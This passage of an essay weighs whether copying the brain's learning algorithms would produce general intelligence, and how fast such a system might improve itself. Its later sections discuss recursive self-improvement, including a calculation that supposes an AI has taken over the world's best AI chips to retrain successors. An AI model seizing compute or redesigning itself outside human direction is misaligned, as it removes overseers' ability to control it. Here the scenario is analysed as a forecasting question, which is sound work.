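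The LessWrong essay predicts that training will need at least 1,000 times more computing power than the best gaming card offers, because replay and imagined practice add computation for each real experience. It describes one exception, in which researchers first trained a language model on about 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple rules on a grid. The model then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster and made slightly better predictions. This saved both data and computation, but far less than Byrnes's guess requires.

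The difference would matter a great deal once someone had the right algorithm. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations could then train such a system. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, however, just running one copy at human speed would take 1,000 gaming graphics cards.

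## Would the copied algorithms add up to general intelligence?

Researchers have one well-supported algorithm for learning from reward, a few for navigation and the senses, and several rival candidates for the cortex. The argument that a full set of such algorithms would produce general intelligence has five premises:

1. Human brains are generally intelligent.
2. They are generally intelligent because of what they compute.
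3. The essential part of that computation is a procedure compact enough for people to find.
4. Ordinary software can run the procedure.
5. A machine that ran it would lack nothing else essential.

The first premise is true by definition here, because general intelligence means the human range of abilities. Good evidence supports the second and fourth. The third and fifth are conjecture, and making one more plausible makes the other less so. An "essential procedure" that includes every instinct and all the innate wiring would leave out very little but may not be compact, while a learning rule alone may be compact but could leave out much more.

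### Could intelligence need more than computation?

The physicist Roger Penrose is the best-known opponent of the second premise. He started from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so they can't be following rules that a computer could follow. He suggested that the brain uses quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells.

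The usual reply is that the statement is certain to be true only if the rules are consistent, and people can't be sure that their own reasoning is consistent. The physical proposal also has problems. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that quantum states in microtubules would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire, ten billion times longer. Supporters dispute Tegmark's assumptions, but nobody has shown that the brain computes this way.

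The fourth premise follows fairly easily from the second, because the same algorithm can run on different hardware. Estimates of the hardware needed to run a copied brain algorithm range from one gaming graphics card to a thousand.

### Byrnes's simple core

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* gives the strongest defence of the third premise. Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet. He thinks this core is the learning algorithm of the cortex, and that the cortex is more or less uniform and starts out randomly wired. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, so on this view an engineer only needs to understand one unit and how it connects to the others.

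Byrnes also points out that human brains evolved on the African savannah, yet people later used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets. A person can learn to fly an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice, using the brain they already have. He expects that one AI design could do the same in any field.

An idea can be short and still hard to find, which may explain why no one has found such a valuable algorithm yet. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs with huge commercial value are rare, but he points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. Statisticians were also confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others developed a simple framework for it.

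A reader who replied to *Foom & Doom 1* accepted that point and used it against Byrnes. The reader argued that the main ideas behind modern language models would fit into a 30-page guide, but that it took years of research to make the models work as well as they do. The reader also thought the brain looked far more complex than a language model.

A short program can still be hard to find. A 10-kilobyte program is a string of 80,000 ones and zeros, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of that length, far too many for any computer to search. Researchers need evidence to narrow the search, and the evidence from neuroscience about the cortex still fits several different algorithms.

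### What fits in a genome

Byrnes offers a second argument for readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform. Whatever the brain's algorithm is, it has to fit into the human genome, which is small by the standards of modern software:

- The whole genome comes to about 750 megabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters takes 2 bits to store.
- Only about 8% of the genome shows signs that natural selection has preserved it. That part comes to about 60 megabytes, and it has to build the liver and the skeleton as well as the brain.
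- Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes happened on the human side. A list of them would take up about 20 megabytes, and most of them probably have no effect.

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the size of the genome with the amount of information needed to specify the brain's wiring. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits (about 460 terabytes), roughly 600,000 times the size of the whole genome.

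The genome therefore can't contain a list of the adult brain's connections. Zador argued that it instead holds compressed instructions for wiring, and that most animal behaviour depends more on this innate structure than on clever learning.

Wiring can be compressed if it follows a pattern. The short instruction "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" could wire up a billion cells. Animals also do complicated things they haven't had time to learn. One species of American mouse digs a long burrow with an escape tunnel, while a closely related species digs a short burrow without one. Mice raised by foster parents of the other species still dig the burrow typical of their own.

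Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested how much useful wiring can pass through such a bottleneck in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used one small network, which played the part of the genome, to generate the weights of a much larger one:

1. Each unit in the large network gets a short label made of ones and zeros.
2. The small network receives the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them.
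3. Training changes only the small network, until the large network that it generates performs well.
4. The researchers then test the large network before it has learned anything for itself.

Suppose the large network has two layers of 1,000 units, with a million connections between them. Ten binary digits are enough to label each unit in a layer. A small network with 20 inputs, 50 middle units and one output has only 1,050 weights, so it compresses the wiring almost a thousandfold.

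Shuvaev and colleagues compressed several standard networks by similar factors, and some of the resulting networks performed nearly as well before any training as fully trained ones. On the more complex problems, the compressed wiring also helped the networks learn new tasks. So a small genome could give a brain some working skills and help it learn others.

This weakens the genome argument considerably. The 750-megabyte limit applies to learning rules, innate wiring and instincts combined, and it doesn't show how evolution divided the space among them. Even 60 megabytes would hold 1.5 million lines of computer code at 40 characters a line, and a program that long would not be simple.

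However, the experiment doesn't show that the human cortex comes with compressed skills. Its networks were artificial, and Byrnes already accepts that the brainstem and hypothalamus contain a lot of innate wiring. Engineers might also replace inherited structure with extra training, which would take more data and computation, but they can't tell from the byte count how much more.

### Instincts as teachers

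Innate drives are the most obvious thing a copied learning rule might lack. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research nonprofit Convergent Research, thinks AI researchers have neglected them. Engineers usually train a network to do one mathematically simple thing, such as predict the next word. In a December 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Marblestone suggested that evolution may have put much of the brain's complexity into its reward functions, with different ones for different brain areas and stages of development.

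Marblestone used an example based on Byrnes's work. A person who hears "there's a spider on your back" feels afraid, although evolution can't have prepared anyone's brain for that English sentence. The fear could arise like this:

1. A crude innate circuit reacts to small, dark, scuttling shapes and sets off alarm.
2. A learning circuit receives signals from the cortex and tries to predict the alarm.
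3. The cortex has learned to recognise spiders in general, and activity that represents a spider turns out to be a good predictor.
4. The sentence produces the same activity in the cortex, so the learning circuit sets off the alarm without any scuttling shape.

The innate part of this can be simple, but it attaches a feeling to an idea the animal had to learn. Reward functions are therefore an efficient use of a small genome. If each took a kilobyte to encode, 10,000 of them would fill only 10 megabytes.

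Drives can also teach an animal what things are. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording discussed this in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), which argued that the brain optimises many different goals within a partly built-in architecture. One of their examples was a computer model that learned to find hands in videos. The model started only with a tendency to detect when something moving makes a still object move. Hands do this often, so the model gathered examples of hands without anyone labelling them. It then learned which way people were looking, because people tend to look at an object as they pick it up.

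A plain learning rule might eventually discover hands and eyes from video alone, but the bias directs the learner to the useful moments. If human learning depends on hundreds of biases like this, premise 5 is false for a copy that contains only the cortex's learning rule. Researchers would also have to find the biases or invent substitutes.

Byrnes agrees that drives are essential, but he seems to think that simple ones would be enough to make a machine capable. In the December 2025 edition of his annual review, *My AGI safety research*, he imagines researchers filling a slot in their code labelled "reward function" with obvious rewards and getting impressive results. He worries that they won't know what to put there to make a very capable system behave well. Marblestone's position implies that the reward function could be a problem much earlier, because a poor choice might keep the system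 from becoming capable at all.

### What Lake and colleagues wanted to build in

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues gave a broader list of missing ingredients. They argued that early in life children already have some grasp of physics, such as that objects don't vanish, and of psychology, such as that people have goals. People then learn by building models of what causes what, and they reuse parts of old models in new ones.

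They illustrated this with *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A person who has learned the game can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, to lose as quickly as possible, or to get close to 300 points without going over. The person keeps the same model of the game and changes the goal. DQN had learned which actions raise the ordinary score, so it would have needed retraining for each new goal.

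The article appeared with replies from many other researchers, who disagreed about how a machine should acquire these ingredients. Matthew Botvinick, Hassabis and others at DeepMind agreed with much of the list but wanted machines to learn the models for themselves, with as little built in by hand as possible. Gianluca Baldassarre and colleagues thought that the overall architecture would be the hard part and that the brain could guide its design. Jennifer Clegg and Kathleen Corriveau argued that culture later updates the abilities children start with, and Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues pointed out that people also learn games like *Frostbite* from one another.

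Language models have since met part of the challenge. They can often pursue a new goal that a user describes in a sentence, although nobody programmed a theory of physics or psychology into them. This supports DeepMind's side of the exchange. But the models learned from text written by people who already had such theories, so their success doesn't show that a learner starting with nothing would acquire those theories as easily.

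### Joining the parts together

Brain algorithms may have to be connected in particular ways to work together, not just added to one another. TD learning needs information about the current situation, replay needs memories worth replaying, and a planner needs a goal. Five copied brain systems would have 20 possible one-way links between them. Since each link could be present or absent, engineers could connect the systems in about a million ways, and they would still have to decide what each link carries.

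Wack argues that these links are central to intelligence. He describes white matter, the brain's long-distance cables, as an active communication system. In his account, the loop between the cortex and the thalamus times signals as they travel forwards and then backwards through the cortex, and intelligence fails if that timing degrades. This is a theoretical proposal, and software could synchronize its parts in some other way. But software that copied each brain area perfectly and left out the timing between them might well not work.

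The links are probably easier to find than the learning rule, because anatomists can trace the main pathways, which are far fewer than the connections between individual neurons. Byrnes expects the links to cause little delay. He says in *Foom & Doom 1* that once researchers understand the brain's main principles, they can look up missing details in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. That is optimistic, because neuroscientists often disagree about what their findings mean.

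### A body, an upbringing and a culture

In a 1963 experiment on movement and learning, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day when two kittens shared a small carousel. One kitten walked around, pulling the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the walking kitten developed normal responses to depth, although the passive one recovered within a few days once it could move about freely.

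The experiment suggests that a brain learns some things from the results of its own actions, but it doesn't show that an AI needs a physical body. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), Byrnes finds it very hard to imagine that a robot body is necessary. He thinks a simulated body might help during training, and that an AI probably needs some set of actions, even if only ones like opening a document at a particular page. Software can supply both, so the lack of a physical body is one of the weaker objections to premise 5.

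An upbringing is harder to replace. Byrnes cites Nicaraguan Sign Language as evidence that the brain doesn't learn by imitation in the way language models do. Deaf children in Nicaragua had no shared language until schools brought many of them together from the late 1970s. They then created one, which developed a full grammar. A language model would never produce grammatical text if it had been trained on none.

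But the same case shows that individual brains need other people. Deaf children who grow up alone among hearing people usually invent gestures with some structure, but not a complete language. The Nicaraguan language became richer as younger children learned it from older ones and changed it. A copy of the human learning algorithm running by itself might have the same limits as those isolated children.

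In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues found other evidence that social learning is important. They gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause. On tests of social skills, including learning a solution by watching someone, the children got about twice as many right as either group of apes.

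This complicates Byrnes's point about farming and rockets. People much like us had existed for perhaps 300,000 years before farming began about 12,000 years ago. Those inventions required the brain's design, but also the knowledge and tools that each generation passed to the next. What billions of people achieved over thousands of years is weak evidence about what one brain-like program could do without help.

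Engineers don't have to rebuild human culture, however, because much of it is already available as text and video. But they would need a machine that can learn from it. People learn with the help of drives that make them watch faces, copy those they admire and care about approval. A machine without anything similar might not learn from the material, even with full access to it. Several copies of the machine could also teach one another, as the Nicaraguan children did.

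Byrnes raises a related safety concern in *My AGI safety research*. He fears that human social instincts may produce good behaviour only in a being that runs at human speed and lives among others of roughly equal power. If so, copying the instincts wouldn't be enough to ensure good behaviour, because they would operate in a very different society.

### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have found a much more general obstacle in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argued mathematically that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from data, however good the data or clever the engineers.

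They imagined an engineer who can collect perfect examples of what people do in various situations. The engineer wants a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves as people do noticeably more often than chance. The proof shows that a fast, reliable method for finding such programs would also solve another problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Someone supplies examples that pair situations with behaviours. They guarantee that either some short program fits the examples perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance.
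2. The task is to work out which is true.
3. Run the engineer's learning method on the examples, then test the resulting program on new ones.
4. If it beats chance, the first possibility must be true. If it doesn't, the second must be.

Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that no one has solved efficiently. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the engineer's method can't exist either, and that systems that appear human-like must be poor imitations.

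The difficulty comes from the number of possible rules. If a situation has 20 features that are each present or absent, there are about a million possible situations. A rule answers yes or no for each one, so the number of possible rules is 2 multiplied by itself about a million times. A learner can succeed only if it can narrow down the possible rules.

Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) objects that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues requires the learning method to work for any pattern of examples, including patterns that encode very hard puzzles. Human behaviour is one kind of pattern, and it might be much easier to learn. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would need to define "human-like" exactly and show that such data is hard to learn. They would also have to consider the biases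 of real learning programs, which make some patterns easier to learn than others.

Guerzhoy's objection is convincing, because a problem's hardness in the worst case is weak evidence that the cases people encounter are hard. Finding the shortest route through a set of places is also NP-hard, but in 2006 researchers found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points.

Even without that flaw, the proof would be a poor fit as an argument against copying the brain. It concerns engineers who try to recover human behaviour from examples, whereas algorithmic copying takes the procedure from biology. Children also learn to behave like people from the examples around them. If the problem is too hard for a general learner, children must succeed because they inherit something that narrows what they have to learn. That would support Zador and Marblestone against anyone who hopes to copy a learning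 rule alone.

### Hassabis, Sutton and Hawkins

Three prominent advocates of learning from the brain disagree about what the essential part is.

Hassabis treats neuroscience as a source of ideas for a system that may combine many parts. He has said large models should be scaled as far as possible, because they will be at least a key component of the first AGI and could be all of it. He has suggested that one or two more breakthroughs may be needed, in areas such as continual learning and long-term planning. He isn't counting on a single compact procedure, so his view doesn't depend on the strong form of premise 3.

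Sutton's view is closer to Byrnes's. He thinks intelligence is mainly learning from experience in order to achieve goals. He told Patel in 2025 that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence, with language a thin layer on top. *Reward is enough* (2021), which Sutton wrote with Silver, Singh and others, proposes that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce perception, language and social skills without a separate method for each. On that view, most of what premise 5 might leave out would develop by itself. The paper gives no estimate of how long that would take, and a process as slow as evolution would be little use to an engineer.

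Hawkins, like Byrnes, thinks the essential part is in the cortex. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021) he argued that an intelligent machine must learn continuously, learn through movement, build many models of each thing and store knowledge by location. He thinks it will need some goals, but not human instincts for survival and reproduction, so he is more willing than Marblestone to leave out the older parts of the brain. The evidence from Monty is too limited to settle whether they can be left out, because recognising household objects requires few drives of any kind.

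### Will language models get there first?

Many AI researchers expect systems based on LLMs to reach general intelligence before anyone works out how the cortex learns. If that happens, the five premises could still be true, since two different designs could both be intelligent. But copying the brain's algorithms would be far less important, and we would know that a machine can be generally intelligent without many of the things a brain has.

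Some people in the industry say software has already reached general intelligence. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined statements that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and Brockman said he personally thought so too. Neither defined AGI or gave a test for it.

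Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is more useful evidence. The test is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments with no written instructions, so a system has to explore each one, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Ordinary engineering therefore removed most of the shortfall on this test. The environments are still small compared with a career or a business, where a person keeps learning for years.

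In 2023 Byrnes called himself an "LLM plateau-ist", meaning that he expected LLMs' abilities to level off before they transformed the world. In December 2025 he still guessed that they would plateau before reaching AGI.

In a note added to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* in June 2026, he said he regretted the word "plateau" but basically stood by the post. He instead compared LLMs to chess programs, which get better every year without showing any sign of taking over the world. He wrote that LLMs might likewise keep improving at some things, but that they will always be bad at other important things.

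In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, with a computer-checkable version of 17.4 million lines, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

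In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes had used this problem as an example of an idea that might be simple and yet take people a long time to find. He also predicted there that LLMs would help discover the next kind of AI only as a tool, comparable to a programming library or a search engine. The proof counts against that prediction, because a tool that can help settle the most famous problem in mathematics might also contribute a lot to finding a learning algorithm.

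Byrnes hasn't given up the main claim. On 4 December 2026, two weeks after Alpöge's announcement, he repeated in *My AGI safety research* that the cortex's learning algorithm is "different from and more powerful than LLMs" (Byrnes, 2026). His only clear revision is therefore the one he made in June, before the results.

The new wording is more accurate than the old but harder to test, since no progress in mathematics could contradict it. Outsiders also can't check Byrnes's full reasons, which he has avoided publishing partly because he thinks they might help someone build dangerous AI sooner.

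A reasonable version of Byrnes's position is testable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Byrnes's example of building a billion-dollar company is different, because each attempt takes years and nobody can rerun it. If an LLM-based system built such a company without human help, Byrnes's prediction would be wrong. If these systems kept failing at long, unrepeatable projects while solving ever harder problems with checkable answers, that would be evidence that the brain has an algorithm they lack.

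## Could such a system improve itself?

A copy of the brain's learning algorithm would improve itself in the first of the three senses, by practice, as learning algorithms do. It could also keep learning for longer than any person lives. But practice changes what a system knows without changing how it learns. Faster improvement would have to come from learning how to learn, or from redesigning the algorithm.

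### Learning how to learn

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow described monkeys that chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which had food under it. Each monkey saw the same pair for several trials and then moved on to a new pair. At first the monkeys took many trials to settle on the right object. After a few hundred pairs, they guessed on the first trial and were nearly always right from the second. They had learned to stay with an object that had food and otherwise switch, a rule that works for any pair.

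Such fast learning is hard to explain if dopamine only makes small changes to connections. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind proposed an answer in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). They suggested that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, until its activity works as a second and much faster learner. They tested this with a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself and can therefore carry information from one moment to the next:

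1. The network plays many short games of the same kind, such as choosing repeatedly between two levers with unknown chances of paying out.
2. On each turn, it receives its last choice and last reward as inputs.
3. A reward prediction error, standing in for dopamine, slightly adjusts the network's connections over many games.
4. The researchers then freeze every connection and give the network new games.

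The frozen network still learned. It tried both levers, settled on the better one, and did about as well as algorithms designed for the problem. In a version of Harlow's test that used pictures, it usually chose correctly after one trial with a new pair.

A network can do this without changing any connections by keeping a running estimate in its activity, much as a person keeps a phone number in mind. Suppose one lever pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%, but the player doesn't know which is which. If the first pull of the left lever wins, the chance that it is the better lever rises from 50% to 75%. A second win raises it to 90%.

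Hattori and colleagues tested Wang's theory in mice in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023). The mice chose between two options whose chances of reward kept switching, and over many sessions they got better at adjusting to recent results. Blocking a process that changes connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, prevented this long-term improvement. In expert mice, the same block did not impair learning from trial to trial, but silencing the region did. As the theory predicts, the slow improvement depended on changes to connections, while the fast learning needed only activity.

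The fast learner can only learn tasks similar to the games that trained it. A network trained only on pairs of levers can't use its activity to learn chess, and the slow rule that trained it doesn't improve. LLMs also learn from their prompts without changing their weights, so engineers have already produced a form of this ability without copying the prefrontal cortex. A copy of the human algorithm might learn this way across many more subjects and remember the results for years.

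### What software has that brains lack

A human-level program would have several advantages simply because it was software. *Foom & Doom 1* lists most of these, though only some depend on the program being brain-like:

| Advantage | What it allows | Does it need a brain-like algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | One trained system becomes thousands | No |
| Speed | Years of thought in weeks | No, but hardware limits it |
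| Added memory | A larger network than any skull could hold | No, but the algorithm must benefit from size |
| Merging | Copies learn separately, then combine what they learned | No, but it is easier for some algorithms than others |
| Adjustable drives | More curiosity, less interest in status | Largely |
| Editable code | The system can rewrite its own learning rule | No |

LLM-based systems already have most of these. A brain-like learner would make copying more valuable, because it could learn a new job from a little experience and then pass the skill to every copy. Byrnes imagines a million fast, enlarged copies of the mathematician John von Neumann who can share thoughts directly. Even if they started out knowing nothing about cryptocurrency, after a day of study they would understand it better than any human expert.

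Byrnes also expects that training that takes a person decades would take the program perhaps a couple of weeks, because he assumes it would learn at least 100 times faster than people, partly by having many experiences in parallel. At 100 times human speed, 18 years of experience would take a little over two months. Fitting it into two weeks would require a speed-up of about 470 times.

### Would knowing the algorithm be enough to improve it?

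People are generally intelligent but have never improved their own learning rule. They don't know what it is, and they couldn't edit it if they did. A program would face neither obstacle, because its designers would have written the rule down.

Understanding its own learning rule doesn't guarantee that the system could find a better one. Programmers understand sorting thoroughly, but mathematicians have proved that any method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items needs a certain minimum number of comparisons, and known methods already come close to it. Backpropagation has been public since the 1980s, and it is still the standard way to train networks even though thousands of researchers have had the chance to replace it. Nobody knows how much the brain's learning rule could be improved.

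A program could at least experiment on itself in ways that people can't. It could copy itself, change one line of the learning rule, train the copy and compare the two. Each experiment would require a training run, though a small one might be enough for a first test. So the speed of redesign depends partly on how much computation training takes and partly on how hard it is to find better rules.

### Zero to thirty person-years

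Byrnes thinks redesign hardly matters, because a brain-like system would become superintelligent without it. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He guesses this would take at most two years, which is enough time for fifteen people to do 30 person-years of work. *AI 2027*, a scenario about LLM-based systems, estimates that crossing the same gap would take millions of person-years.

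His main reason is the "simple(ish) core" of intelligence that he thinks the cortex contains. He also argues that brain-like systems would spend most of their development looking useless:

1. LLMs gain most of their ability by imitating human text, so they become useful early but struggle to go beyond what people already know.
2. A brain-like system wouldn't imitate in this way. Like AlphaZero, it would have to work its way up from nothing.
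3. Anything that could stop it from surpassing people would probably also have stopped it from using language or doing useful research.
4. So by the time it impresses anyone, its developers have already solved the hard problems.

The first step looks weaker now that LLM-based systems have proved theorems that no person had managed to prove. If LLMs can become very capable, the other steps could still be right, but a brain-like system would be less special.

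Byrnes explains the lack of self-improvement with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving further

In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. The research effort grows with each generation, so progress can speed up even as the work gets harder. Byrnes gets a similar result by assuming that the work is easy enough for ordinary human effort. He accepts that recursive self-improvement could also happen, but thinks it would only shorten an already short period.

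### Why critics expect a slower climb

One reader replied to *Foom & Doom 1* that language models took years to refine, despite their simple core. The same reader expected weaker versions of a brain-like system to arrive first. An early one might need 1,000 times more computation than a brain to reach the same level, but companies would still build it if it were useful, using the huge data centres they already have for LLMs. On this view, somebody would use a large cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research, and would do so more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on one gaming card.

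The same reader thought developers could add imitation to a brain-like system, or combine the system with an LLM, to get useful results earlier. Byrnes answered that people don't learn by automatically repeating what they hear. If Bob says something puzzling, Alice asks what he means, and Byrnes expects that making her repeat it instead would slow her learning. That is plausible for people, but engineers don't have to copy human learning exactly if a mixture works better.

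They also disagree about what Go shows. In 25 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the world's 1,000th best player to somewhat better than the best, which seems to support Byrnes. But its final version used a larger network and trained for much longer. Allowing for this, the reader estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more computation. Before AlphaGo, Go programs had also spent many years below the best humans.

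Another reader argued that because natural selection works in small steps, the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that each helped when they first appeared, so a partial copy should be partly useful. A third replied that steam engines also developed step by step, but a piece-by-piece copy of a modern one may not run until the last piece is in place. The evolutionary argument applies less well to engineers than to animals, because engineers may copy the parts in a different order from the one in which they evolved.

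Past progress on language models gives some idea of how quickly people refine a known algorithm. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Six years of better methods reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7, while better data reduced it by a factor of 12. The improvement in methods comes to only about 24% a year.

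That pace supports the critics if a brain-like algorithm would also need years of adjustment. But most of the gain came from better text, which a brain-like system might not need. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, Byrnes argues that the many small improvements to LLMs mostly reflect the models' dependence on data and computation. The experiment used small models and fairly easy tests, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for the largest systems.

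### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Cannell, who described the brain as a universal learning machine, doubts that software could suddenly become far more intelligent than people. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023), he argues that the brain is close to a Pareto frontier, where improving one feature of the design, such as its energy use, would make another worse, such as its size or speed.

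He was answering Yudkowsky, who had written that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. Cannell doesn't dispute that the theoretical limit is far away. He argues that no practical machine could get near it:

1. The brain handles about 10¹⁴ signals between neurons per second and uses about 10 watts to do so, or 10⁻¹³ joules per signal.
2. A millionfold improvement would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules per signal.
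3. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so that would pay for erasing about 30 bits at the theoretical minimum.
4. Handling a signal means reading a stored strength, doing some arithmetic and storing the result, all of it reliably. Cannell concludes that an ordinary computer couldn't do this within the budget.

Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory use less energy, but he expects them to be enormous, slow or hard to protect from errors. This is a good argument against a tiny, cheap superintelligence, but much less of an obstacle for a company that can give its system a million times the power a brain uses.

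Cannell's argument about software matters more here. He says evolution explored designs for intelligence over hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at similar ones, and that AI researchers have since rediscovered them. A design thousands of times better would therefore have to be unusually well hidden. He compares this with video games, where programmers usually got close to the limits of a new console within a few years. He allows for "perhaps a few" tenfold improvements in software, but he thinks developers will need many of them just to reach human level.

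Readers raised two good objections. One reader pointed out that Einstein's brain wasn't much larger than average, and asked why software couldn't go further in whatever direction his brain did differ. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates differences in ability, and that among the 100 billion people who have ever lived, nobody seems to have been ten times better than von Neumann. But this comparison only measures how much human brains vary, and they all have nearly the same design.

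The other objection was that the argument would also rule out humans pulling far ahead of chimpanzees, which they did. Cannell thinks they did so through language and culture, and that such a change can happen only once. The tests on children and apes support him on the importance of culture. But people have to teach each generation from the beginning, whereas a program could take minutes to copy everything it had learned, so copying might bring a further change of the same kind.

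Cannell also tried to calculate how quickly a system could redesign itself. He assumed that each new version would need ten times more training than the last, and that a system had somehow taken over the world's million or so best AI chips. In 2023, those chips could do about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a week. The last row of the table applies his method to Byrnes's guess that training would take a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4:

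| Operations needed to train a human-level system | Operations for the next version | New versions in one week |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ (Cannell's high estimate) | 10²⁷ | None |
| 10²⁴ (Cannell's low estimate) | 10²⁵ | 2, and half the training for a third |
| 2 × 10²² (Byrnes) | 2 × 10²³ | 4 |

Cutting the computation needed for training 5,000-fold therefore allows only four more versions, because each version needs ten times as much as the last. The world now has far more chips, but ten times as many would add only about one version to each row. The result depends mainly on the assumed tenfold increase between versions. A system could avoid this limit if it found a learning rule that needs less computation, instead of training a larger network.

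Some readers who rejected the idea of a jump within a few days still expected rapid change. One thought software improvements alone might make AI 10 to 1,000 times better before slow hardware progress limited further gains, with a hundredfold improvement taking perhaps 6 to 12 months.

### AI systems are already speeding up AI research

LLM-based systems now help to develop their own successors. The clearest measure of the result is pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

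loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A perfect predictor would score 0. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives this record for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that most of AI's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that other methods mostly make use of it.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). OpenAI's models began to solve one open mathematical problem after another at a loss of about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from about 37% at a loss of 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. So a modest-looking drop in loss can accompany a very large gain in ability.

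Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

AI help with research is one possible cause. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second OpenAI report called *Research acceleration* (2026) followed in November and measured how agents were changing the company's work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by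 Task* (2026) gives its main figures:

| Task | Completed without human help, March | Completed without human help, October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing the code that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agent computing in a day. OpenAI says that people remain central to the work and still choose its research priorities.

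Agents also contributed ideas. Huxiu reports that one researcher on GPT-6.2 Astra credited a key insight to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another researcher's idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change.

But another good explanation for the sudden fall in loss is that OpenAI finally combined a backlog of human ideas with unused computing power. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company's president described the model that appeared around March 2026 as the result of two years of research.

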